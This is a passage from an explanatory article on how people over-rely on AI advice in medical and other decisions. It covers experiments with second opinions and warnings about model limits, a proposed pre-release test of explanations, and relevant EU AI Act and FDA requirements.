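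The experiment by Benk and Miller adds some support for withholding recommendations. People who explored evidence without a recommendation kept nearly the same criterion as people without AI. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

In the trauma experiment, however, organised patient information alone did not clearly improve decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the information alone as without AI (95% interval 0.79 to 1.98), and 1.80 times as high with the information and a recommendation. The difference between the two displays was not significant, and part of it probably didn't come from the recommendations, because answers that clinicians settled on before the recommendation was due were also more accurate in the recommendation condition (64%, against 55% with information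 alone).

### Adding a second opinion

A second opinion might expose an AI's mistake without requiring people to find it themselves. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that judged 15 of 20 correctly. Some also saw another person's judgement. The second opinion made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong advice but more likely to reject its correct advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

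In the published regression, a typical person judging a typical review accepted wrong advice about 79% of the time without a second opinion, and 55% of the time when someone who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it. For correct advice, the same disagreement lowered acceptance from 87% to 67%. The disagreement made people more doubtful by about the same amount whether or not the AI was right.

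In a repeat with 516 people, second opinions again reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct advice, and two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than the group without them. Results were similar whether people were told the second opinion came from a person or another AI. In a further test, people could choose when to request a second opinion. This sometimes reduced overreliance without making people reject more correct advice, perhaps because they asked mainly when they already had doubts.

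The participants probably did not read much of the reviews. The median time for the whole first experiment was 176 seconds, or less than 9 seconds for each review of almost 300 words. Someone who hasn't read the review can't settle a disagreement between two advisers, so a second opinion may be more useful to a doctor who has examined the patient. In medicine, a second opinion would also take a colleague's time.

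### Telling users about the model's limits

Warren and colleagues' second kind of safeguard explains how reliable the AI is. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who did not need medical training. Each saw 15 skin lesions with an image classifier's melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Before starting, some learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's result. Other groups saw confident predictions, uncertain predictions, one of each, or no examples.

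The warning about limits had small and inconsistent effects on how much people trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. It had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system after the researchers controlled for other differences between people. The examples made little difference, whether they showed the AI at its best or at its worst.

The set of 15 lesions that people happened to see explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, somewhat more than the additional 5.4% explained by the introductions. The gap was much wider (30.6% and 3.2%) when Ventura and colleagues measured how far trust departed from the AI's actual performance. But that performance varied between the sets, which would produce much of the gap even if everyone had trusted the AI equally.

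Participants' trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were correct. A clinic that wants its staff to learn from experience when to doubt an AI would have to tell them how their patients' cases turned out.

Participants only rated the predictions, so the warning's effect on decisions is unknown. It could have made people reject more of the wrong predictions, more of the correct ones, or neither.

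### A test to run before release

These experiments suggest a test that developers could run before releasing an explanation, though it is not an established standard.

1. Run the model on a random sample of the cases it will meet in use. Keep all the wrong outputs and a random selection of the correct ones.
2. Show each output and its explanation to several intended users who don't know the right answer. Ask whether the explanation is reassuring or concerning.
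3. Estimate d and f, the shares of wrong and correct outputs with concerning explanations, and report the uncertainty of both.
4. Randomly assign other intended users to see the outputs with explanations or with AI-only support. Compare their decisions separately for correct outputs and for each important kind of error.

The third step needs far more cases than an ordinary test set contains. If a model gets 95% of 500 test cases right, only 25 outputs are wrong. If users find the explanations for 15 of these concerning, d is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 77%. If they also find the explanations for 48 of the 475 correct outputs concerning, f is 10%, with a much narrower interval of 8% to 13%.

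In this example, a concerning explanation raises the chance of an error from 5% to 24% (15 of the 63 outputs with concerning explanations are wrong). By the condition derived earlier, 24% is too low to justify reversing the output, but it could justify asking a colleague.

To estimate d to within 10 points either way, the developer would need about 92 wrong outputs, which means about 1,840 cases. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the developer would need about 9,200 cases. If missed tumours and false alarms need separate estimates, the developer would need a separate set of errors for each.

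The fourth step needs many decisions as well as many cases. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in how often users overrule wrong outputs takes about 385 decisions on such outputs in each group. Twenty clinicians who each saw 20 wrong outputs would supply 400, but decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar, so the test would need more clinicians. The errors should also vary, so that a few unusual ones do not determine the result.

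Before looking at the results, the developer should decide how the harm of accepting a wrong output compares with the harm of rejecting a correct one. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, explanations lead users to reject 5 more of the 50 wrong outputs but 9 more of the 950 correct ones. Accuracy falls slightly, but if accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the explanations are clearly worthwhile.

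Tests of a language model that cites sources should also vary those sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* suggests showing physicians correct and wrong recommendations, each with sources that support it, sources that only share its topic, sources that contradict it, or no sources. This would show whether physicians respond to the content of the sources or only to their presence.

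Even in a well-run test, users may be more alert than they would be at work if a fifth of the cases contain errors, because errors at work are rarer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task are too narrow as measures of clinical support. For example, a tool that doesn't change a diagnosis might still help a doctor notice sooner that a patient is deteriorating. This is a good reason to measure more than reliance, but the test is still needed because a tool with other benefits can mislead people.

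### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and the triage of emergency patients, as well as the AI in many medical devices. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

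**Article 13** requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article therefore does not require a heat map or a written reason for every output. It also does not require evidence that such an explanation improves decisions.

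Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't require developers to test how people respond to wrong outputs, but it is hard to see how they could demonstrate effective oversight without doing so. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures they have defined in advance, which could include how often users overrule errors.

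Under **Article 86**, people can ask for an explanation if they believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. This applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a rejected loan applicant challenge a mistake, but the explanation comes too late to help the bank employee decide. Article 86 also does not cover most diagnostic devices, because they are high-risk as regulated products and do not appear on the list.

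The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. The guidance explains when such software is not legally a medical device and so avoids the FDA's device review. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the recommendations themselves. The FDA advises developers to use plain language to describe the software's data, logic and validation results.

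This condition makes explanations legally important but doesn't require proof that they improve decisions. Developers must make independent review possible, but they could do so with citations that most users never read. The physicians using CORA could open its sources, and the study still found false reliance.

Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, however well it explains its output. It is a medical device, and the FDA may ask for a study of how clinicians perform with it. Such studies usually compare clinicians with and without the whole tool, so they can't show whether its explanations help or harm.
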